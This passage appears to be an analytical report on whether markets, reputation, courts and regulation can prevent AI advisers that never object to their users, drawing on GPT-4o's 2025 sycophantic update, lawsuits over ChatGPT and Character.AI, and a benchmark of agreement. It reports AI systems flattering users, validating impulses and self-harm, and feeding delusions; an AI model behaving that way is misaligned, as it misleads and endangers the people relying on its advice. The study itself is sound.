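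A frontier vendor can see much more of how its model is used, because developers' instructions pass through its systems. OpenAI already uses automated monitoring to look for possible breaches of its usage policies, and an instruction never to criticise the user would be easy to find. But its Model Spec lets developers override the rule against sycophancy, so OpenAI would first have to decide that such an instruction was a breach.

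App stores and payment firms could still make it harder for ordinary people to find an AI adviser that never objects, particularly if its maker advertises it that way. They would have much less effect on a seller that describes its product more mildly, and none on someone who already has the model on her own computer.

### How long the frontier vendors' lead lasts

Open-weight models are the most direct way round the frontier vendors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the best ones by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

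At that pace, frontier vendors that withheld a capability from never-objecting advisers would only delay when those advisers got it. Suppose a frontier model learns in January to find hidden liabilities in a company's accounts. With a four-month lag, an open-weight model could do the same in May. If a fine-tuner then needed a month to train out the objections, the founder could have a never-objecting adviser with that skill in June.

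Advice on many decisions doesn't require the newest AI capability. Comparing the combined company's earnings with its interest bill takes simple arithmetic, and so does hiding the comparison in an optimistic forecast. For that sort of advice, a frontier vendor's lead gives it no leverage over the founder.

The frontier models' lead of about five months matters more if the rival's owners negotiate with the help of the latest one. To avoid being behind, the founder might use a frontier adviser and put up with its objections. But she would have to accept them only if the frontier vendors enforced a minimum level of objection that customers couldn't remove, and OpenAI's present rules let her use the capable model with the objections switched off.

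### Customers who go elsewhere

A minimum standard for when AI advisers must object would hold only if every frontier vendor kept to it. If each of five vendors had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all five would is about 33 per cent. They could improve those odds by agreeing on a common rule, but each would still know that the first to break it could win every customer who disliked objections.

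In 2026, the US defence department fell out with Anthropic over restrictions on how it could use the company's models, and turned to other vendors. The dispute shows that a large customer can buy AI elsewhere if it dislikes one vendor's rules.

The dispute was about permitted uses, so it is better evidence about refusal than about objection. A customer whose vendor forbids a use has to switch vendors or give up the use, while one who dislikes objections can often ignore them or tell the model to stop, and so has less reason to switch. Vendors may therefore face less pressure to stop their models from objecting than to drop limits on use, at least from customers who can tolerate being contradicted.

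A government or large company may not need a vendor, because it can commission its own adviser without relying on other buyers or on anyone's permission to sell. Most governments and large companies could not afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but they could afford to adapt an open-weight one. The hypothetical fine-tuner's costs of $300,000 a year are 3 per cent of what the founder's company earns and 0.15 per cent of the price she wants to pay for her rival, and they would be negligible for a head of state.

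The political leaders and chief executives whose decisions most worry MacAskill and Davidson are thus among the people best able to get an adviser that never objects without relying on the market. Few would need to ask for one explicitly. A leader could complain whenever the system contradicted him and let his staff adjust it until he stopped complaining.

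## Whether reputation deters vendors

A company free to sell an adviser that never objects may still fear that the product would damage its reputation. If a founder's adviser encourages her to make a ruinous acquisition, she won't renew her subscription, and she may warn every other founder she knows. A vendor that depends on subscriptions could lose more from her anger than it gained from an adviser that agreed with her.

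### What a good name is worth

The standard account of how reputation deters cheating comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assumed that no court would enforce a seller's promises and that managers placed no value on honesty for its own sake. Such a seller still delivers the promised quality if the present value of the profits it expects from future customers exceeds what it would gain by cheating.

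In their model buyers tell one another everything, so a seller that cheats one customer loses them all in the next period. Bad advice is harder to spot. Suppose instead that a flattering vendor has a chance q of exposure each year, and that exposure ends its business. It earns m a year from honest advice and an extra g from flattery. At an interest rate of r, honesty is worth m/r today and flattery is worth (m + g)/(r + q), so honesty pays better when

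q > r × g/m

Even a small risk of exposure can keep a vendor honest. A vendor with 10,000 subscribers and a yearly margin of $60 on each earns $600,000 a year. If flattery would add 10 per cent to that and the interest rate is 10 per cent, honesty is more profitable whenever the yearly chance of exposure is above 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, honesty is worth $6 million and flattery $4.4 million.

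Bad advice damages a vendor's reputation only if the founder learns that it was bad and blames the adviser. In the experiments on demand, people often mistook agreeable replies for objective ones. By the time her shortfall appears, the founder may also blame somebody else.

Reputation also deters a vendor only if the vendor has future profits to lose, so more competition can weaken the deterrent. Klein and Leffler's central result is that if competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, future customers are worth nothing to a seller, and it will always cheat. If rivals cut the vendor's honest profit to $60,000 while flattery still added $60,000, the vendor would stay honest only if its yearly chance of exposure were above 10 per cent.

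All of this concerns sellers that break their promises. A vendor cheats in Klein and Leffler's sense if it advertises impartial advice but supplies an adviser that backs the founder's decisions. A vendor that openly promises this support keeps its promise by providing it. Its customers would feel cheated if the adviser objected, so concern for its reputation would lead the vendor to keep the adviser agreeing.

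### When agreement looks like quality

Reputation can push a vendor towards agreement even when its customers want only the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show this for newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation*, and their reasoning carries over to advisers.

Suppose the founder believes that any deal she likes has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. Some advisers always know whether a deal is sound, and the rest judge correctly 90 per cent of the time. She can't tell which kind she has, and she never learns how the deals turn out.

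Over 100 deals, she expects a perfect adviser to approve 80 and object to 20. An ordinary adviser that reports honestly will approve 72 of the 80 sound deals and 2 of the 20 bad ones.

| Out of 100 deals | Perfect adviser | Ordinary adviser, honest | Ordinary adviser, protecting its name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| Objects | 20 | 26 | 20 |

Ordinary advisers object more often than perfect ones, so an objection is evidence that an adviser is ordinary. If the founder initially thinks hers is equally likely to be either kind, an approval raises the chance that it is perfect to 52 per cent, and an objection lowers it to 43 per cent. Her inference is correct given what she believes about deals, and doesn't depend on vanity.

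To pass for a perfect adviser, an ordinary one will therefore turn 6 of its 26 objections into approvals. About four of those six objections would have been right. If the principal were 85 per cent sure of her deals, the adviser would suppress 7 of its 22 objections, so the most confident principals lose the largest share of objections.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant their reporting because readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that newspapers can slant even when readers have no such taste, and that this can leave both readers and newspapers worse off. An honest vendor's advisers could therefore drift towards agreeing with customers even if every customer sincerely asked for the truth.

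However, the drift stops well short of an adviser that never objects. If ordinary advisers approved everything, only perfect ones would object, so a single objection would prove an adviser's quality. An ordinary adviser would then do better by objecting occasionally.

### Advice that customers can check

Prompt feedback reverses the result. If the founder always finds out whether a deal was sound, an adviser best protects its reputation by reporting what it believes. She doesn't always have to find out, though. Suppose the adviser starts with the same view of deals as the founder and values its reputation in proportion to her confidence in it. With the numbers above, Gentzkow and Shapiro's formulas imply that the adviser reports honestly once she has about a 30 per cent chance of learning the truth.

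Their evidence comes from forecasts that people can check within days. When American weather forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time. Sports editors at the *New York Times* showed no overall bias towards the two local football teams in their predictions from 1994 to 2000, though local readers would presumably have liked predictions that favoured those teams.

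When readers can't check a report, they put more trust in sources that match their beliefs. In one survey, nearly 30 per cent of conservatives but under 15 per cent of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. That pattern fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, but it would also appear if people just liked hearing that they were right.

Reputation gives a vendor more reason to be honest the sooner its users learn whether its advice was right. A café owner who asks whether customers will accept a higher price for coffee finds out within a week, so the vendor has good reason to be honest with her. It has much less reason to be honest with a founder who won't find out for a year, and reputation gives it no reason to be honest with a man who never learns whether he should have called his brother.

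The same chatbot may advise all three. People who have checked its answers on small matters may trust it on large ones, so a vendor could earn its reputation by getting coffee prices right and lose little of it by approving bad acquisitions. An honest adviser also gets no credit for some of its best work. If the founder drops the deal because her adviser objected, she never sees the $11 million loss it prevented, and she may always wonder whether she gave up a fortune.

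Gentzkow and Shapiro describe two other protections, but neither helps the founder much. A newspaper whose readers are evenly split between opposite beliefs reports honestly, because slanting its coverage would please one half at the expense of the other. But a chatbot answers each user separately, so it can approve the deal when the founder asks and criticise it when her sceptical finance director does.

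Independent rivals can also keep a newspaper honest by exposing its false reports. In the model, though, the rivals learn the truth after the first report appears. A second adviser that the founder consults before she buys has no more information about next year than the first.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the best real test of whether reputation deters a large vendor. The company began releasing an update to the model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

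OpenAI later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, and it supplied them.

OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

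OpenAI's tests before the launch gave mixed results. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update. None of the tests used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy.

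By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change its mind about the new version of GPT-4o. It altered the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users in a trial liked the model.

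The speed of the retreat suggests that a well-known company will not keep selling flattery that the public ridicules. But people recognised this praise on sight because it was so lavish. They had not caught GPT-4o giving advice that turned out badly, since hardly any plan could have failed between Thursday and Monday. If the model had left out the founder's interest bill without also calling her a genius, they would have had much less to notice.

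The trial users had liked the model that embarrassed OpenAI a few days later. Each of them saw only their own conversations and had no quick way to check the advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect people in that situation to take agreement as a sign of quality. A vendor that relied on customer ratings alone would have had no reason to withdraw the model.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI kept the restored version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT until 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes what followed as a backlash, a series of apologies and a strategic retreat. Within days, OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying customers.

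*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the character "Rui" and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others were angriest that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

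After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, its head of ChatGPT confirmed in September that the service might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) shows that the complaints continued after GPT-4o came back and peaked around its final retirement.

OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January and carried it out on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had built what people liked about the model into its successors, including settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Lawsuits over GPT-4o gave the company another reason to retire it, though the announcement doesn't mention them.

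The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because only paying customers had been able to choose it since August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1 per cent could represent about 100,000 people. If they wanted agreement, the hypothetical fine-tuner would have 20 times as many potential subscribers as it needed to break even.

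In Klein and Leffler's model, customers who get a bad product leave and warn everyone else, but GPT-4o's most devoted customers campaigned to keep it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-4o is going away on February 13* quotes a petition that demanded access "indefinitely". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

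Reputation therefore pushed OpenAI in both directions. The company lost standing with the wider public when GPT-4o flattered people too obviously, and with devoted users when it took the model away. It gave way to the public in April and to the devoted users in August, and it retired the model once few people still chose it.

### Where the users went

Several companies offered these users substitutes, as they should have if the market always replaces what one vendor withdraws, but most of the substitutes were imperfect.

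Some companies resold access to GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI had kept available through its API, the service that lets other firms build products on its models. In August 2025, Willison predicted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* a small but determined rush to websites that offered the model this way. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT users fear GPT-4o will soon be removed* recommended one of them, Poe, but noted that other chatbots that had offered GPT-4o were quickly moving to GPT-5.

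The resellers depended on OpenAI's permission. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company withdrew the API version that matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o on 17 February 2026, four days after it retired the model from ChatGPT. Older versions remained available, though OpenAI scheduled one for removal on 23 October. Wu notes that OpenAI has never released a permanent copy of the withdrawn version, so people who missed it could not buy exactly the same model.

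Quiroz-Gutierrez describes other users who were training their own versions using the original. OpenAI later closed one way to do this when it barred new customers from its fine-tuning service in May 2026. Anyone can still fine-tune an open-weight model, but it would only imitate GPT-4o's style.

Reports differ on which large rival gained most. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) found that users who considered themselves in relationships with an AI most often recommended Claude, while TechRadar reported that Gemini was the preferred destination and Claude was also popular. The human partner in one couple with a TikTok account described moving the AI partner, "Rowan", to Claude two months earlier and selling instructions to others. Rowan now spoke through a separate voice generator and a messaging app.

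Small companion platforms also tried to attract ChatGPT 4o users. One of them, Nastia, published a page called *Best ChatGPT 4o Alternative*, whose title claims that 800,000 users were leaving. That number comes from an advertisement and isn't evidence of how many users left.

Many of the protesters may not have switched to another provider. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and could classify the content of 57,419, of which only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives. In 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users said that nothing else was as good. Lai likewise found few stories of people moving to another provider, and suggests that users who thought of their companion as part of GPT-4o could not imagine moving it. Both studies cover people who joined a campaign to save the model, so they probably miss those who left without protesting.

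The episode supports a modest version of the claim that some vendor will always step in. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, resellers, rivals and companion platforms offered something like it almost at once. But the restored GPT-4o sometimes objected, and people who wanted only agreement had little reason to choose Claude, which Anthropic checks for willingness to push back. Most people who sought these products seem to have wanted a particular character rather than constant agreement.

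### Sellers with no name to lose

Klein and Leffler assume that a seller caught cheating can't return to the same trade under a new name. But if customers turn against a three-person company's "executive coach", the company can close the app and release the same fine-tuned model next month as a "founder's companion". It loses only what it spent on a logo and on finding customers.

People who give models away have even less at stake, since they have no future sales to lose. Releasing a model that doesn't argue would embarrass Google, but it improves the reputation of someone like Hartford among users who dislike models that do.

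Buyers may also fail to blame the vendor responsible. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, a bad one hurts the whole industry, not just its maker. A founder who doesn't know which model her coaching app runs on, or what its system prompt contains, may conclude from a bad experience that AI gives poor advice. The flattery then hurts every other vendor's reputation too.

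Anonymity does limit what such a seller can charge. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith's observation that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals. In Klein and Leffler's theory, buyers pay extra to a firm that has sunk money into its brand, because the firm would lose that money if it cheated. An anonymous vendor can't charge that premium, which adds to its difficulty in winning over principals with as much at stake as the founder.

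### Candour as a selling point

A vendor could instead try to build a reputation for objecting, but it would struggle to prove that its adviser is candid, because buyers cannot check this before they buy. When the adviser does object, a founder who is 80 per cent sure of her deal has to decide whether it is being candid or is simply wrong. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, she will doubt its judgement.

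The vendor could supply the missing feedback itself. It could have its adviser assess 200 acquisitions that took place after the model's training data ended, then publish how many of the failures the adviser warned against and how many of the successes it wrongly opposed. That would give the founder a record similar to the weather forecaster's, and an adviser that approved all 200 would be easy to spot.

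OpenAI has come close to advertising candour, with mixed results. After April 2025 it promised to steer its models away from sycophancy, and it said GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Many of GPT-4o's most devoted customers took this as an insult. By January 2026 OpenAI was promoting its newer models' warmth and promising fewer "preachy" replies. A vendor can be both warm and candid, but OpenAI evidently found warmth easier to sell.

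A third party might value an adviser's candour more than the principal does. A bank that the founder asks for $160 million would want to know whether her adviser objected, and it could refuse to lend until it had seen an assessment from an adviser with a good published record. She could still consult an adviser that never objects in private, but she couldn't expect its approval to get her the loan.

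## Whether liability and regulation can close the market

A court or a regulator might be able to stop a vendor from selling the founder an adviser that never objects, whereas a bank can only refuse to lend to her. If vendors had to pay for the losses their advisers' agreement caused, some would raise their prices and others would let their advisers object again or leave the market.

Suppose a vendor earns an extra g a year from an adviser that never objects. Each year there is a probability p that the adviser's agreement causes a loss of h, which the vendor must pay. Selling agreement is then worthwhile only if

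g > p × h

In the earlier example, flattery added $60,000 a year to a small vendor's profits. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a customer loses $20 million by following its advice, the vendor's expected liability is $1 million a year. To cover that, it would have to raise the annual price for each of its 10,000 subscribers from $120 to $220, and many would cancel.

All this assumes that the injured customer wins in court. None of the leading cases against AI companies has reached a verdict.

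### What the courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion platform Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

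At that point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the design was defective or that it caused the death. No jury considered either question. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

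*Raine v. OpenAI* is more directly about agreement. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, list GPT-4o's heightened sycophancy among the design choices they say made ChatGPT dangerous. They rely on strict product liability, which can hold a maker liable even if it wasn't careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

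In February 2026 a California court grouped *Raine* with 11 similar suits under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The order doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that several of the people who died were adults. One of them, Zane Shamblin, was 23. According to the suit over his death, he told ChatGPT that morning that it was time to end his life, and it answered with an affectionate farewell. Of the allegations in these suits, this one comes closest to describing an adviser that never objects.

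Another of the grouped cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and his own estate has brought a separate federal suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge allowed the federal suit to continue, holding only that the two cases differed enough to proceed at the same time.

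In three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A month later, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

### Whether agreement can be a defect

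American courts have long been reluctant to treat bad advice as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable.

An adviser that never objects resembles both the machine and the book. If it wrongly tells the founder that her deal is sound, that statement looks much like a wrong entry in the encyclopedia. But if it approves 200 deals out of 200, good and bad alike, its maker has arguably designed it badly. Conway's distinction between design and ideas leaves room for this design argument, though she didn't have to decide whether agreeableness alone could be a design defect.

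Even a clear ruling that chatbots are products would do little for the founder. In the United States, strict product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property, but not purely financial losses. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but keeps much the same limit. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money lost on a ruinous acquisition.

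The founder would have to sue for breach of contract or negligent advice instead. Contracts for business software commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year, which would be $120 for a subscription of $10 a month.

### Proving that an objection would have helped

The founder would also have to prove that she would have heeded an objection. Suppose that, of every 100 founders who love a bad deal, 90 go ahead if their adviser agrees and 60 go ahead if it objects. An objection would then have stopped 30 of the 90 who bought. Each of the 90 has a one-in-three chance of being among those 30, but a civil court usually requires a probability above one half. If the court had only these figures, all 90 would lose, and the vendor would pay nothing for the 30 bad purchases it had caused.

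A founder could do better with evidence about herself, such as an earlier deal she dropped after an adviser objected. Her chat history might help too, though it would also show how badly she wanted the company.

Research on average effects is unlikely to fill the gap. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that in the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while the ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on extremity. A court would rarely conclude from a shift that small that one conversation decided a $200 million purchase. The experiment is less informative about people who talk to a chatbot for months, like two plaintiffs in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) who say ChatGPT's manipulation left them psychotic.

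A Florida pastor has brought one of the few suits about an adult's ordinary decision. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. He has a physical injury and can point to statements he says were false, whereas the founder has only a financial loss and her adviser may have told her nothing untrue.

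If she had also written the instruction to agree, the vendor could reply that it gave her what she asked for. That defence would not work against the estate of Soelberg's mother, because she never chose the chatbot.

### Suits by the states

State governments can avoid some of these difficulties because consumer-protection laws often let them act against misleading business practices without proving what each customer would otherwise have done. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, they claim that ChatGPT is designed to win users' trust by being agreeable. They want orders that would force OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

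Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent. The alleged harms include poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, so the suits cover much more than children and self-harm. If the states won on those points, frontier vendors would have a strong reason to make their advisers object more often.

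But the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A small firm that advertised its adviser as always taking the customer's side would not be making such a claim. The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. That theory depends less on advertising, but it would be hard to apply to a bad acquisition.

### What the new rules cover

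Most of the new rules on chatbots deal with minors, self-harm or disclosure. A few come closer to agreeableness itself.

| Rule | Main requirements | Does it reach agreeableness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure that a companion is AI, a procedure for suicidal users, extra protections for minors | No |
| New York's companion law | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human, a procedure for suicidal users | No |
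| Washington State's HB 2225 | Similar duties, plus limits on manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged | Partly, for minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Limits on dependence and emotional manipulation, extra protections for minors | Partly, for emotional services |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A ban on harmful manipulation and deception | Only in serious cases |

SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It exempts chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a corporate adviser could easily be exempt. A suit against Google may test how far the law extends to general assistants. The parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and that Google violated SB 243, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

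New York's law took effect in November 2025 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Under either state's law, a companion platform could remind the founder every three hours that she is talking to a machine and still praise her deal each time.

California's Assembly Bill 1064 would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Washington passed a narrower law in 2026 that counts excessive praise as manipulative when it is meant to build a minor's attachment or prolong use. These provisions are for minors, so neither would have protected the founder.

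China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from using emotional traps or misleading information to push users into unreasonable decisions. That wording fits the founder's problem much better than anything in the California or New York laws. But an adviser that discusses interest rates without playing a character would probably not count as a service that engages users emotionally.

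The European ban has applied since February 2025 and protects adults too. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An AI "executive coach" with secret instructions never to criticise might fall under the ban if it caused its users significant harm. It would be much harder to call an AI deceptive if the founder using it had knowingly asked for one that never objects.

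### Regulators that name sycophancy

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that these outputs might break existing laws and asked for safeguards such as independent audits and recall procedures. The letter was not limited to children, but it created no new legal duties.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them. Its questions focused on children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study, so they did not ban any kind of product.

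The fullest plan for regulating sycophancy is Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025). It proposes that companies:

- recall a chatbot if they can't control its dangerous sycophancy
- make named executives responsible for the problem
- keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue
- check training data for rewards for agreement
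- tell users directly if they received harmful sycophantic replies

According to the plan, companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily because it may cost them money. A compulsory check on training data would expose a company that had drifted towards agreement by following customers' ratings. It would do less about a firm that deliberately sells an adviser that never objects, since that firm already knows what its data rewards. A recall order would matter more for such a firm, but the proposal doesn't define how much agreement is dangerous.

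An American law that required advisers to object would also face a free-speech challenge, because it would force companies to express disagreement. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post certain notices, and it declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. Courts accept short factual disclosures more readily. A label stating that an adviser always supports its user would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to object, and it would at least warn a founder who thought the adviser was impartial.

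### Sellers with nothing to seize

Even a perfect law can't make a vendor pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He showed that people and firms too poor to pay for the harm they might cause take too little care, and engage too much in risky activities. If the vendor's assets are A, it compares its gain with

p × min(h, A)

where min(h, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. If the small vendor owns only $200,000, its expected cost is $10,000 a year instead of $1 million, well below the $60,000 it gains from flattery. It would need assets of more than $1.2 million before the threat of a lawsuit outweighed the gain.

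That threshold rises when claims are hard to prove. If only one injured customer in ten could win, the vendor would need more than $12 million in assets before liability deterred it. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge a vendor for the risk or refuse to cover it, but a seller that ignored the law would also ignore the insurance requirement.

Character.AI shows that a product can survive after its maker can no longer pay what it owes. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Legal trouble was probably not the only cause, since the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

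In December a new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the app and its models, subject to a judge's approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) confirms that the platform is to keep running. State attorneys general objected to the transfer of users' private data and complained that the buyer's owners and funding were undisclosed, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). American bankruptcy courts can often let a buyer take over a business without the old owner's debts, so lawsuits may ruin a company without taking its chatbots offline.

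Some sellers are hard to sue. A vendor abroad may have no property in the founder's country, in which case she would need a foreign court to enforce any judgment. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, there may be no seller. She could try to sue whoever published the model, but the European directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and an American court might treat a published model as speech.

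Suing a wealthier company further up the supply chain can help when there is one. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, Judge Conway let claims against both proceed, and Google joined the settlement. If frontier vendors could be held liable for what their customers built, they would have a reason to forbid customers from instructing a model never to object, which OpenAI's rules currently allow. That would also push some customers to open-weight models.

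### Shrinking the supply

Law can make advisers that never object scarcer and more expensive without removing every seller. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No court had found it liable, but it faced lawsuits from families and a federal inquiry, and California had just passed SB 243. The threat of liability, along with pressure from regulators and the public, was apparently enough to make a large platform give up a group of customers.

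The restriction did not close the market. Infobae, citing court documents, reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered as belonging to under-18s. Adults kept their access, and the platform still had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. Some teenagers probably gave a false age or went elsewhere, but a 15-year-old now has to make an effort to get what once took a few taps.

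Goedecke argues that the largest companies matter most because they can train models directly on the behaviour of huge numbers of users, which lets them make more compelling models than a small firm could. Large companies also have the most assets to lose, so liability works best on the vendors he considers most dangerous. He compares the regulation he wants to building codes, which stop builders from skipping safety steps to save money.

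In the earlier example, 300 vendors, each 2 per cent likely to sell an adviser that never objects, made it almost certain that at least one would. If the law drove out 285 of them at random, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. In practice, the 15 left would tend to be the poorest, the most distant and the least worried about lawsuits. If each of them were 20 per cent likely to sell one, the chance would be 96 per cent. The founder could probably still find such an adviser, but she would have to look harder and trust a company that she might never be able to sue.

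The law can also discourage buyers. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company without informing themselves properly. A board that relied on an adviser built to approve everything would struggle to show that it had informed itself any better. Its conversations with the adviser would also leave a record. In the Krafton case, the chief executive's conversations with ChatGPT became evidence against his company. A founder who had told her adviser to leave out all criticism would have to explain that instruction if her shareholders sued.

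## What is on sale today

Testing products already on the market is a direct way to check whether the founder could buy an adviser that never objects. Researchers have tested how readily general assistants and companion platforms agree with their users, but they have done much less testing of open-weight models that hobbyists have altered to be more compliant.

### How assistants answer "right?"

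A user who writes "Luna is the better choice, right?" has shown which answer she wants. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how much the word "right?" changes a model's answer. The first version, in July, covered 45 models, and the October version covers 106 from more than twenty vendors.

Parikh used 20 decisions. Half were matters of taste, such as what to name a cat, and half were weightier, such as which job to take. He asked about each one neutrally ("Is Luna the better choice?"), then with a confident "right?" at the end, and then with a tentative "maybe?" instead. He proposed each option in turn, so that any preference a model had between them would cancel out, and told the models to reply only yes or no.

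On average, the models said yes to 48 per cent of the neutral questions, 41 per cent of those ending in "right?" and 68 per cent of those ending in "maybe?", but results varied enormously between models. The figures below are percentages of replies that agreed, and some may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
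| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 4 | 44 |
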